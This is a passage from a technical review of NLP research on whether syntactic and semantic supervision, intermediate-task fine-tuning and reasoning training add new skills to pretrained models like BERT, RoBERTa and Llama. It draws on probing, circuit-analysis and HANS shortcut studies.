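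p(w) ∝ p_left(w) · p_right(w) / q(w),

where q(w) is how common the word is overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first teacher gives "bark" a probability of 0.10 and "chase" 0.05, the second gives them 0.001 and 0.04, and the words are equally common. The products are 0.0001 and 0.002, so "chase" comes out 20 times as likely. The 12-layer BERT then learned from two targets with equal weight, the teachers' probabilities and the true hidden word.

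Kuncoro and colleagues tried four versions of the method. The table compares the test-set scores of ordinary BERT and a version they selected on validation data.

| Test | Ordinary BERT | With grammar teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase structure, news text | 95.35 | 95.70 |
| Phrase structure, other kinds of text | 89.04 | 89.76 |
| Labelled dependencies | 95.13 | 95.23 |
| Semantic roles | 86.08 | 86.39 |
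| Coreference | 72.71 | 73.69 |
| CCG supertags, frozen probe | 93.88 | 95.2 |
| CoLA | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| Average of seven other GLUE tasks | 84.2 | 83.5 |

The gains are small in points because ordinary BERT was already good at most of these tasks, but on the supertagging probe, training with the teachers removed more than a fifth of the remaining errors. As a control, Kuncoro and colleagues trained another BERT with teachers that had learned from the same sentences without trees. It mostly did worse than ordinary BERT, so the gains came from the grammar and not from distillation.

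BERT's grammar was therefore incomplete despite its high probe score, and supervision improved it on nearly every test that targets grammar, including CoLA. It did not improve on the rest of GLUE. Kuncoro and colleagues conjecture that those tasks rely more on the meanings of words, and that BERT lost a little of its knowledge of meaning because the teachers' training corpus was small. Since BERT still had grammar to learn, the lack of a gain on most of GLUE probably means that these tasks needed little of what it was missing.

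### Supplying semantic structure

Wu, Peng and Smith (2020), in *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies*, tested the other half of the prediction, that explicit teaching helps where probes find less linguistic knowledge. They used semantic dependency graphs, which link each verb or other predicate directly to the words that fill its roles. In "Mary wants to push John", a syntactic tree attaches "Mary" only to "wants", but a semantic graph also links "Mary" to "push" because she would do the pushing.

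They first measured how much of each structure a linear probe could extract from frozen vectors. The probe had to build the whole analysis of a sentence, finding the links as well as labelling them. For comparison, they trained a full parser on the same data, adding extra layers and allowing the pretrained weights to change.

| RoBERTa | Structure | Linear probe | Full parser | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
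| 12 layers | Syntactic | 81.7 | 95.2 | 13.5 |
| 12 layers | Semantic | 70.7 | 94.2 | 23.5 |
| 24 layers | Syntactic | 77.7 | 95.3 | 17.6 |
| 24 layers | Semantic | 67.7 | 94.4 | 26.7 |

With the 12-layer model, the probe got the entire semantic graph right for 3 per cent of sentences and the entire syntactic tree right for 14 per cent. BERT showed the same pattern. These gaps show that the structure was hard to extract, not that it was missing, since fine-tuning on about 34,000 labelled sentences closed them. They look much larger than the gaps in edge probing because Tenney and colleagues told their probe which words were linked and let it use a hidden layer.

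Wu and colleagues then gave RoBERTa the semantic structure during fine-tuning, in a method they call SIFT. An automatic parser produces the graph for each sentence, and a small network on top of RoBERTa passes information along its links. If hᵢ is the vector of word i, one step of this network computes

hᵢ′ = ReLU( Σᵣ Σⱼ Wᵣhⱼ / nᵢᵣ + W₀hᵢ ),

where j runs over the words linked to i by relation r, nᵢᵣ is their number, each relation has its own table of weights Wᵣ, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector for "push" can thus take in that of "Mary" as its agent and that of "John" as its patient. For comparison, they ran a version that used syntactic trees instead. These are the results for the 12-layer RoBERTa on the GLUE development sets:

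| Target task | Training examples | RoBERTa | With syntactic trees | With semantic graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 79.0 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| MRPC | 2,700 | 90.1 | 90.4 | 90.5 |
| STS | 5,800 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| QQP | 363,000 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| MNLI | 392,000 | 87.7 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
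| Average, with a second MNLI set | | 86.4 | 86.7 | 87.0 |

Semantic graphs gave a consistent but small improvement, about twice that of syntactic trees. On HANS, the semantic version rejected more of the false conclusions that only reuse the premise's words (71.0 per cent against 68.1). On a set of hand-made inference problems, it did better on predicate-argument structure and logic but worse on word meaning and world knowledge.

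Training on semantics helped more on average than training on syntax, but the gap means less than it seems to. On RTE, where both helped most, they differ by 0.1 points. Half of the average gap comes from CoLA, the grammar test, where one would expect the syntactic trees to do better.

### Parser quality, added parameters and small target sets

A model may ignore added grammar because the automatic parser makes too many mistakes. *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?* (Sachan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this by giving BERT syntax trees of different quality for semantic role labelling. The first column of scores is for a network placed on top of BERT, and the second is for one that feeds the trees into BERT's own layers.

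| Source of the trees | Words attached correctly | Trees on top of BERT | Trees inside BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trees | | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| General-purpose parser | 84.2% | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| Parser trained on the same kind of text | 92.7% | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| Human annotators | 100% | 90.1 | 91.0 |

Human-annotated trees added about 3 points, while automatic trees added nothing, even when the parser was more than 92 per cent accurate. The 24-layer RoBERTa also gained 2 points from human-annotated trees. Sachan and colleagues infer that automatic trees mostly repeat what BERT already encodes. In the third row, though, the model trained on human-annotated trees and received the parser's trees only at test time, so it may have relied on them too much. The role labels in this corpus also follow the phrases in the human-annotated trees, so these trees partly reveal where each argument begins and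 ends. Even human-annotated trees did not help with recognising names.

Parser quality therefore matters, but it does not explain the main results. Swayamdipta and colleagues' chunker was 97 per cent accurate and its labels added nothing to ELMo, whereas the semantic parser that Wu and colleagues used had an F1 of about 92.5 and its graphs helped.

Added parameters are a more serious rival explanation for SIFT's gains. Its graph network adds between 3 and 118 million weights to RoBERTa's 125 million. Adding syntactic trees through a similar network produced half the average gain, and feeding the semantic graphs to a different type of network produced a gain of only 0.1 points, so the network's design mattered about as much as the graphs' content. Wu and colleagues also had more settings to tune for SIFT than for plain RoBERTa, and they reported only development scores.

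Two of their other comparisons bear on whether RoBERTa itself learned anything. In the lighter version of SIFT, the graph network shares RoBERTa's weights during training, and the researchers remove it before the test. That version kept half of the average gain, which suggests that some of the benefit went into RoBERTa's weights. But when they trained RoBERTa to produce the semantic graphs alongside the target task, its average fell to 85.5 and its RTE score fell from 79.0 to 71.1. This last method is the most similar to an intermediate task, because the model has to learn the structure from labels.

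The size of the target task's training set explains much of the remaining variation in results. When Wu and colleagues trained on MNLI, SIFT's gain grew from 0.2 points with all 392,000 examples to 1.5 with about 2,000 and 2.6 with 392. Similarly, Kuncoro and colleagues found that their grammar teachers removed 16 per cent of BERT's phrase-structure errors with 5 per cent of the training data, compared with 7.6 per cent with all the data. *Syntax-augmented Multilingual BERT for Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) reports that pretraining a syntax module helped on small semantic-parsing datasets but made only a marginal difference on XNLI, the multilingual version of MNLI.

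The same pretrained model, with the same probe gap, gained ten times as much with little data as with plenty, so the probe gap alone can't explain the size of the gain. The result is compatible with the idea that explicit structure teaches something. A model with 392 examples benefits from structure that it could have learned from 392,000, which is the pattern we would expect if explicit training made that structure easier to extract.

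### Grammar in larger models

In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026), Wang, Tu and colleagues trained models with up to a billion weights on text that included parse trees. These models read and predicted "(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)" instead of "Cats chase mice". The brackets make the text longer, which gives the model more steps of computation per word. To control for this, the researchers trained other models on text with one or two meaningless pause tokens after each word.

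The benefit for grammar shrank as the models and their training data grew. On BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one, models with 500 million weights trained on 0.8 billion tokens of BBC news scored 72.3 without trees and 83.7 with them. Models with a billion weights trained on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text scored 79.7 and 81.0. The kind of text also changed, but a smaller benefit is what one would expect if a model can learn most of what the trees teach from enough plain text.

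On 11 other tasks, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and SocialIQA, the billion-weight model averaged 53.2 without trees and 55.9 with them. It averaged 55.8 with two pause tokens after each word, so extra computation alone could account for nearly the whole gain. The models with trees still did better than those with pause tokens on both grammar tests, so teaching grammar improved grammar but little else, as it had with Kuncoro and colleagues' BERT.

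*GiLT* (2026) reports better results from explicit grammar. It adds dependency graphs to GPT-2, and the resulting model beat an ordinary GPT-2 on RTE, SST-2, MRPC and STS, as well as on tests of grammar. The ordinary model was trained on the same additional text, so extra text does not explain the difference, but extra computation might.

### Whether gains follow the probe gaps

Wu and colleagues' results allow the most direct check, because they used the same models and the same kind of probe for two structures. In the 12-layer RoBERTa, the semantic gap was 23.5 points and the gain 0.6, while the syntactic gap was 13.5 points and the gain 0.3. The larger gap came with the larger gain, as predicted. But two pairs of numbers are weak evidence of a trend, and it does not hold in the 24-layer model, where the semantic gap was wider, at 26.7 points, yet semantic graphs again added 0.6.

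The match is even looser between studies. Glavaš and Vulić trained the 12-layer RoBERTa on syntactic dependencies as an intermediate task, and its MNLI score fell by 0.7 points. Wu and colleagues gave the same model the same type of dependencies as a graph, and the score rose by 0.2. In Kuncoro and colleagues' experiments, errors fell most on supertagging, where the frozen probe had already scored 94.

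A probe gap measures how much a model could still learn about a structure, or how much easier that structure could become to extract, but not whether the target task needs it. For grammar, both the gap and the need seem to be small on most language understanding tasks, so the objection from probing is right about the practical outcome, even though BERT had more grammar to learn than the objection assumes. The small gains from training on semantic structure are mild evidence against the objection.

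Swayamdipta and colleagues, Glavaš and Vulić, Kuncoro and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all taught models structure, in the form of phrases, dependencies or links between predicates and their arguments. None of them tested the explicit teaching of common sense or inference, two of the skills for which probing evidence is weakest.

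## Comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning

Whatever a model learns from a labelled task must end up in its weights, so researchers can look for it by comparing the model's internals before and after fine-tuning. These studies concern fine-tuning in general, and the researchers train a pretrained model on one labelled task without going on to a target task. The results are still relevant to the dispute because that task is often MNLI, a common intermediate task.

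### Probe scores before and after

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on MNLI, on dependency parsing and on SQuAD, which involves finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. They then froze each model and trained the edge probes of Tenney and colleagues on its vectors. The table gives the F1 scores for pretrained BERT and the change in points after each kind of fine-tuning. The last column is for BERT with random weights.

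| Probing task | Pretrained | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Constituents | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| Dependencies | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 | −18.2 |
| Entities | 96.2 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −10.0 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −6.2 |
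| Proto-roles | 84.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −12.2 |
| Relations | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −40.5 |

Fine-tuning on MNLI lowered all eight scores, but seven of the drops are under a point, about the size of the variation between repeated runs. By this measure, it taught BERT nothing new about grammar, roles or coreference, and made it forget very little. Fine-tuning on parsing raised the constituent score by 4.4 points, so the probes can detect a gain when training teaches something they test.

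On the semantic-role test, the frozen BERT's score fell by 0.4, while RoBERTa gained 31 points in the 110-pair study, where the researchers did not freeze the model. The two models differ, but this is what one would expect if RoBERTa gained so much because its run without intermediate training had failed.

None of the probes tests inference, the skill that MNLI is supposed to teach, so training on MNLI may still improve it. That training may also make a skill easier to extract, which the F1 score of a probe trained on many labels does not measure.

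After fine-tuning, BERT answered 83 per cent of MNLI questions correctly, so something in it had clearly changed. To locate the change, Merchant and colleagues picked 5,000 tokens and computed the similarity between the vectors of each pair, before and after fine-tuning. The correlation between the two sets of similarities is 1 if training has preserved all the relations between tokens. On Wikipedia sentences, the correlation for the MNLI model was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. Only the top few layers had to change for the model to do well on MNLI, and a version cut down to three layers did about as well as the full one.

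Fine-tuning on parsing changed BERT much more deeply, starting from layer 4 or 5, even though probes of the pretrained model had already labelled dependencies with an F1 of 95.5. An edge probe only has to label a given link, whereas a parser also has to find it. A model with a high probe score before fine-tuning can therefore still have a lot to learn about the same subject.

Fine-tuning BERT on MNLI changed its vectors for MNLI text much more than its vectors for Wikipedia sentences, even when the MNLI input was only a premise. If the same holds for intermediate training, MNLI should help most on target tasks that resemble it, such as RTE.

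### Where grammatical information goes

In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six GLUE tasks each. They used linear probes to test every layer for information about parts of speech, chunks and word-level semantic tags.

After fine-tuning on most tasks, probes of BERT did as well as before up to layer 9, but after MNLI their accuracy began to fall between layers 5 and 7. In RoBERTa and XLNet, accuracy began to fall at layer 5, and in the upper layers it dropped by more than 35 per cent in RoBERTa and 70 per cent in XLNet. The best layer of each fine-tuned model still came within 2 per cent of its pretrained score, because the lower layers retained the grammatical information that the upper layers had largely lost.

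They then ranked all the neurons in each network (the individual numbers in its vectors) by how much a part-of-speech probe relied on them. The table shows the accuracy of probes that received only the top or bottom 5 per cent of neurons.

| Model | Highest, pretrained | Highest, after MNLI | Lowest, pretrained | Lowest, after MNLI | Lowest, after SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.0 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 94.2 |
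| RoBERTa | 96.7 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 84.8 | 60.4 |
| XLNet | 96.5 | 94.9 | 91.2 | 41.1 | 35.2 |

Before fine-tuning, almost any 5 per cent of the neurons was enough to identify parts of speech. After fine-tuning, the information was still there but in fewer neurons, except in BERT. Merchant and colleagues had studied only BERT, so their finding that fine-tuning causes little forgetting is partly specific to that model.

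Fine-tuning on RTE, MRPC and STS left more grammatical information in the upper layers than fine-tuning on SST-2, QNLI and MNLI did. Durrani and colleagues suggest that linguistic knowledge matters more for the tasks that preserve it, but dataset size is a simpler explanation. RTE, MRPC and STS are much smaller than the other three, so with the same settings for every task, the model gets far fewer updates that could overwrite this information.

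They also removed whole layers. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell only from 86.4 to 84.4 without its top six layers, but fell to 61.6 without its bottom six. They link this to the grammar in the lower layers, though removing those layers also removes every other kind of input the upper layers build on.

Intermediate training on MNLI helps RoBERTa even though it removes grammatical information from the model's upper layers. The benefit therefore can't come from more grammatical information in those layers, which agrees with the objection from probing.

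### The classification marker's vector

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, asked whether a change in probe accuracy means that a model's linguistic knowledge has changed. They fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (which reuses the same weights in every layer) on CoLA, SST-2, RTE and SQuAD, and probed each layer with the three SentEval tests that use altered sentences.

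The linear probes use either the vector of the classification marker or the average of all the token vectors in a sentence. This table shows how many points fine-tuning added to the score on swapped words, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

| Model | CoLA, marker | CoLA, average | SST-2, marker | SST-2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
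| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

The pretrained models already encoded word order, spread over the tokens of the sentence, and CoLA mainly made more of it available in the marker's vector. All three models' scores rose after CoLA when the probe read only the marker, but most of the gain disappears when the probe reads the average. The gains were also not large enough to beat a pretrained model whose vectors the researchers averaged.

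RoBERTa's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, support this. Mosbach and colleagues measured how widely the marker spreads its attention by the entropy −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ, where aᵢ is the share that goes to token i. The entropy is zero if the marker attends to one token and three bits if it attends equally to eight. After training on CoLA, the entropy rose sharply in the last three layers. It hardly changed when they instead trained RoBERTa to classify from the average of its vectors, since the classifier then didn't rely on the marker to collect information from the other tokens.

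To investigate the losses after SST-2, they put the pretrained word-prediction layer back on each fine-tuned model and measured how well it predicted hidden words. Prediction got worse after both tasks, especially SST-2. Replacing the top layers with their pretrained versions reversed the decline, so the harmful changes were near the output. They could not tell whether the linguistic information was gone or still there but unreadable by a linear probe.

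They therefore warn against interpreting either kind of change as knowledge gained or lost, and note that Pruksachatkun and colleagues had used probing scores as a sign that a model had acquired a skill.

Mosbach and colleagues' results also give some support to Chang and Lu's bridge hypothesis. Pretrained RoBERTa did much worse than BERT at detecting swapped clauses from the marker, but better than any other model at detecting them from the average. They attribute this to RoBERTa's pretraining, which had no objective that used the marker.

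Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, compared marker vectors on twelve tasks, including MNLI, HellaSwag and Cosmos QA. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the lower layers still resembled the pretrained model after fine-tuning, while the upper layers resembled one another but no layer of the pretrained model. The change between the two groups was abrupt. A new output layer trained on the pretrained model's marker vectors did poorly at every depth, so those vectors did not contain the answer in a form that a small classifier could use.

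In Merchant and colleagues' BERT, by contrast, fine-tuning on MNLI hardly changed the relations between ordinary tokens before the last layer. The two studies used different models and measures, but they suggest that fine-tuning changes the marker's vector much more than the other tokens' vectors. They do not settle whether the changed vector represents the sentence's meaning in general or only what the training task requires. The pattern is not universal, since Phang and colleagues found no such clear division in ELECTRA, a model pretrained to spot replaced words.

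### Easier to extract but less in use

Some training methods discourage a model from relying on shared words, the shortcut that the HANS problems expose. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested whether these methods also remove the shortcut from BERT's vectors.

One method trains a second, weaker model that picks up mostly shortcuts, and uses its mistakes to decide which examples matter. If p_b is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label and p_m the probability from the main model, the loss on one example is

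−(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m,

where γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one to which it gives 0.2 has a weight of 0.64. The main model thus learns mostly from examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

Mendelson and Belinkov then trained a linear probe on the marker's vector to detect the shortcut's cue. In one test, the cue was that all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. In the other, it was that the second sentence is a continuous stretch of the first. They used compression to measure how easily the probe could extract the cue. Compression is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe, divided by the number needed with one. The table also shows accuracy on the HANS problems where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

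| BERT | Shared words, compression | Shared words, HANS | Stretch, compression | Stretch, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.9 | | 1.9 | |
| Trained on MNLI | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Trained on MNLI against shortcuts | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

The model trained against shortcuts relied on them much less, yet the cue was easier to extract from its vectors. Someone who judged by the probe alone would have concluded that the model relied on shortcuts more. In the method shown above, raising γ from 1 to 4 made the cue steadily easier to extract. Across three datasets and several methods, compression rose with robustness in six of seven comparisons, although each comparison covered at most eight models. This may be because a model has to detect shared words to discount them.

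Ordinary training on MNLI also made the cue easier to extract, with compression rising from 1.9 to 3.2. Here a labelled task clearly made a property of the input more accessible to the output layer. That property is a relation between two sentences, and it can be misleading.

On SentEval's linguistic tests, by contrast, training on MNLI lowered compression on at least eight of nine, from 2.41 to 1.61 for swapped words and from 3.05 to 2.38 for tense. It also made word order harder to read from the marker, whereas CoLA had made it easier. The marker's vector thus seems to hold the information its training task requires, not the whole meaning of the sentence. This would help explain why intermediate tasks that all train the marker differ so much in value, as CoLA and HellaSwag did in Chang and Lu's study.

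### The same circuit, made stronger

More recently, researchers have looked for circuits, the sets of components that together do a particular job. Many of these components are attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to remember which thing is where. A model reads sentences about seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and has to complete "Box F contains the". The study compared Llama-7B, a pretrained model from 2023, with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic problems.

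They found the circuit by path patching. They ran Llama on a text and on a scrambled version of it, replaced the output of one head at a time in the normal run with its output from the scrambled run, and kept the heads whose replacement most lowered the probability of the right answer. The circuit has 72 heads. They then switched off all the other heads in each model.

| Model | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with Llama's 72 heads |
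|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% |

The same heads accounted for most of the performance in every model, and they worked the same way. Some heads find the position of the right object in the text, others pass the position on, and the last group fetches the object's name. When the researchers copied the outputs of the fetching heads from Goat or FLoat into Llama, Llama's accuracy rose to match that of the fine-tuned models. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism.

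The 72 heads account for less than half of the improvement, though. They gave Goat 73 per cent, 7 points above Llama's 66, while the full Goat model gained 16 points. The circuit the researchers found in Goat has 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus about a hundred more. The additional heads do the same kinds of work, so fine-tuning greatly enlarged an existing mechanism.

Among the circuit studies, this study is the closest match to intermediate-task training, because Goat and FLoat improved at tracking objects after training on arithmetic. It shows that training on one task can improve another by strengthening what pretraining had already built. But the pretrained Llama could already track objects, scoring 66 per cent where guessing would score 14. Prakash and colleagues also caution that they examined only one task and three fine-tuned models.

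### New connections between old parts

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that such results may not apply when a pretrained model does a task badly. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion weights, on five kinds of arithmetic. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 from 18 per cent to about 80 per cent.

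Wang and colleagues described each circuit as a network of components and the connections between them. At several points during training, they scored every connection by its effect on the answer and kept the top 5 per cent. The components mostly stayed the same, while the connections changed two to three times as much. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit by reconnecting existing parts. Some of the measured change may come from the cut-off, since a small change in a connection's score can move it into or out of the top 5 per cent.

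In another experiment, which resembles the transfer of skills, they trained the model on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, which it had answered correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. Of the 100 most important connections in the resulting circuit, 69 also appeared when they merged the separate circuits for addition and multiplication. The two separate circuits shared 51. A merged circuit includes more connections and should overlap more anyway, so the difference is only modest evidence that the combined task reuses parts of the simpler ones. They also did not train the model on the simple tasks first, as one would with an intermediate task.

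### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Since 2025, researchers have asked the same question about reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Developers make them from pretrained models by reinforcement learning or by distillation from a stronger model's written reasoning.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model stops and tries another approach, often with the word "Wait". They gave the same reasoning texts to the pretrained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and to a version of it distilled from DeepSeek's R1. For each model, they averaged the internal vectors from shortly before a backtracking step and subtracted the average over the whole text. The two resulting directions were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74, where 1 means identical.

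Adding the pretrained model's direction to the distilled model's vectors made the distilled model backtrack more, but adding either model's direction to the pretrained model never had this effect. Pretraining had therefore produced the direction, and distillation had connected it to a new behaviour. The direction did more than raise the probability of "Wait", but it was also active in many places where no backtracking followed, and Ward and colleagues believe it is one of several triggers. They studied only one pair of models. Their result bears on the objection from probing because it shows that a probe can find the same direction before and after training even though the model's behaviour has changed.

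Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the difference between the pretrained model and the reasoning model in each of nine pairs. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result, and for each kind learned a vector that steers the pretrained model towards such steps. The pretrained model then wrote the solution, while the reasoning model ran alongside it and determined which vector to add and when.

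The method worked much better for models trained by reinforcement learning than for distilled ones. On a set of 500 competition maths problems, a pretrained Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 61 per cent. Steering it towards the version trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 96, raised its score to 82. Steering it towards a distilled version, which scored 98, raised its score only to 66. On average, steering recovered about 76 per cent of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 11 per cent for the distilled ones. With random vectors in place of the learned ones, the pretrained model did worse than without steering.

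Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms or adds new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distillation might be due to a weakness in how they found the vectors.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, reached a similar division by tracing circuits. Distillation and other supervised training brought many attention heads into the circuit, and most of them stayed. About two-thirds of the original model's heads also remained active. Reinforcement learning made fewer changes, and heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. Training does not add components to the network, so these heads are new only in that they now matter for the task.

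Their tests of what the new heads do are less conclusive. Switching the heads off in a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights lowered its score on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, from 26.6 to 16.6, but doing the same in the 7-billion version raised the score from 43.3 to 46.6. The exam has only 30 questions, so the drop amounts to three questions and the rise to one.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes reasoning as a sequence of hidden states with rules for switching between them. Transplanting these dynamics from reasoning models into pretrained ones improved the pretrained models' performance on difficult problems. The paper, which covers models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, attributes the gains from reasoning training to a general reorganisation of how the model proceeds.

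Fine-tuning on an intermediate task like MNLI may change a model more as reinforcement learning does than as distillation does, where Venhoff and Park and their colleagues found more that was new. MNLI training and distillation are both supervised, but distillation provides a full example of how to reason, word by word, whereas an MNLI label only identifies which of three answers is right. The model has to learn how to reach that answer, as it does in reinforcement learning, and adapting its existing mechanisms may be the easiest way. A more direct test would trace the circuit that RoBERTa uses for RTE in a model fine-tuned on RTE alone and in one trained on MNLI first. If the second circuit had the same parts working more reliably, the intermediate task would have strengthened an old mechanism. If it had connections that RTE's 2,500 examples never produce, MNLI would have taught the model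 a new way to judge what follows from a sentence.

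## Whether models use the skills they encode

Probes recover good information about who did what to whom from the vectors of the pretrained 12-layer BERT. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same model on MNLI and tested it on sentence pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", where the first does not entail the second. BERT scored 0 per cent on pairs of this type. If it already encoded the roles, it was not using them to judge entailment. Training BERT to use them would then add something new, and probing the pretrained model could not have ruled that out.

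### The word-overlap shortcut

The questions come from HANS, which several of the studies above used to test for shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues built it around three rules that a model might pick up from inference data. The last two columns show how many MNLI training pairs fit each rule and how many break it.

| Rule | Case where the rule gives the wrong answer | Pairs that fit | Pairs that break it |
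|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence entails anything made only of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| A sentence entails any unbroken stretch of itself | "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| A sentence entails any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

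Each row's count includes the rows below it, since every clause is also a stretch and every stretch is made of the sentence's words. The first rule gives the right answer for 89 per cent of the pairs it applies to. The 261 exceptions do little to steer a model away from the rule. In 133 of them, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can get these right by learning to answer "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears.

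HANS has 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates, and the rules give the right answer for half of the pairs. BERT got nearly all of that half right and did far worse than chance on the other half, though it scored 84 per cent on MNLI. On that second half, it did best when the false conclusion came from a sentence with "and" (39 per cent) or from a clause after "if" (49 per cent). On a sample of HANS, crowd workers averaged 76 per cent and linguists 97 per cent. The crowd workers did equally well on both halves, so the rules don't explain their mistakes.

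McCoy and colleagues argued that BERT encoded the relevant grammar. The pretrained model is good at choosing verb forms that agree with their subjects, which requires distinguishing the subject from the object, and they thought training on MNLI was unlikely to have changed this ability much. Later probes by Merchant and colleagues support this argument, since training on MNLI hardly changed BERT's score on semantic roles.

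McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that copies of the same pretrained model can vary widely in how they use a skill. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the 12-layer BERT on MNLI, changing only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on MNLI, but their scores on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. Because all 100 began with the same pretrained weights, a probe of the pretrained model gives one score for all of them.

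This also bears on MNLI's use as an intermediate task, because the usual three passes through the data mostly failed to teach the 12-layer BERT to rely on who did what to whom.

Larger models did better on HANS, as did models fine-tuned for longer. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned on MNLI for 20 passes. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Their 12-layer BERT averaged 62.5 per cent on HANS overall, and their 24-layer RoBERTa averaged 77.1. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, got up to 82 per cent from the large RoBERTa, while versions of BERT with fewer than 12 layers stayed close to 50. Their 12-layer BERT averaged 54 per cent with one training program and 69 with another,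 so small differences between studies mean little.

Tu and colleagues traced the improvement to a few training examples. By their count, 727 of MNLI's 393,000 pairs share all their words without being entailments. When they removed the non-entailment pairs with the most shared words, most pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. So pretraining let these models learn from rare counterexamples, but they still needed some counterexamples to reject the shortcut.

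### A missing skill or a missing connection

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) sets out two explanations for BERT's failures. Under the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, the pretrained vectors lack some of the necessary syntax. Under the Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT extracts the syntax, but MNLI has too few examples that show syntax matters for inference.

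The two explanations make different predictions about adding examples to MNLI. If only the connection is missing, a few examples of one construction should be enough, and the improvement should spread to other constructions. If the syntax is missing, BERT has to learn each construction from scratch, which should take many more examples and help little with other constructions.

To test this, Min and colleagues swapped the subject and object in sentences from MNLI. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and they labelled the pair a non-entailment. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training data and fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT 15 times with each amount.

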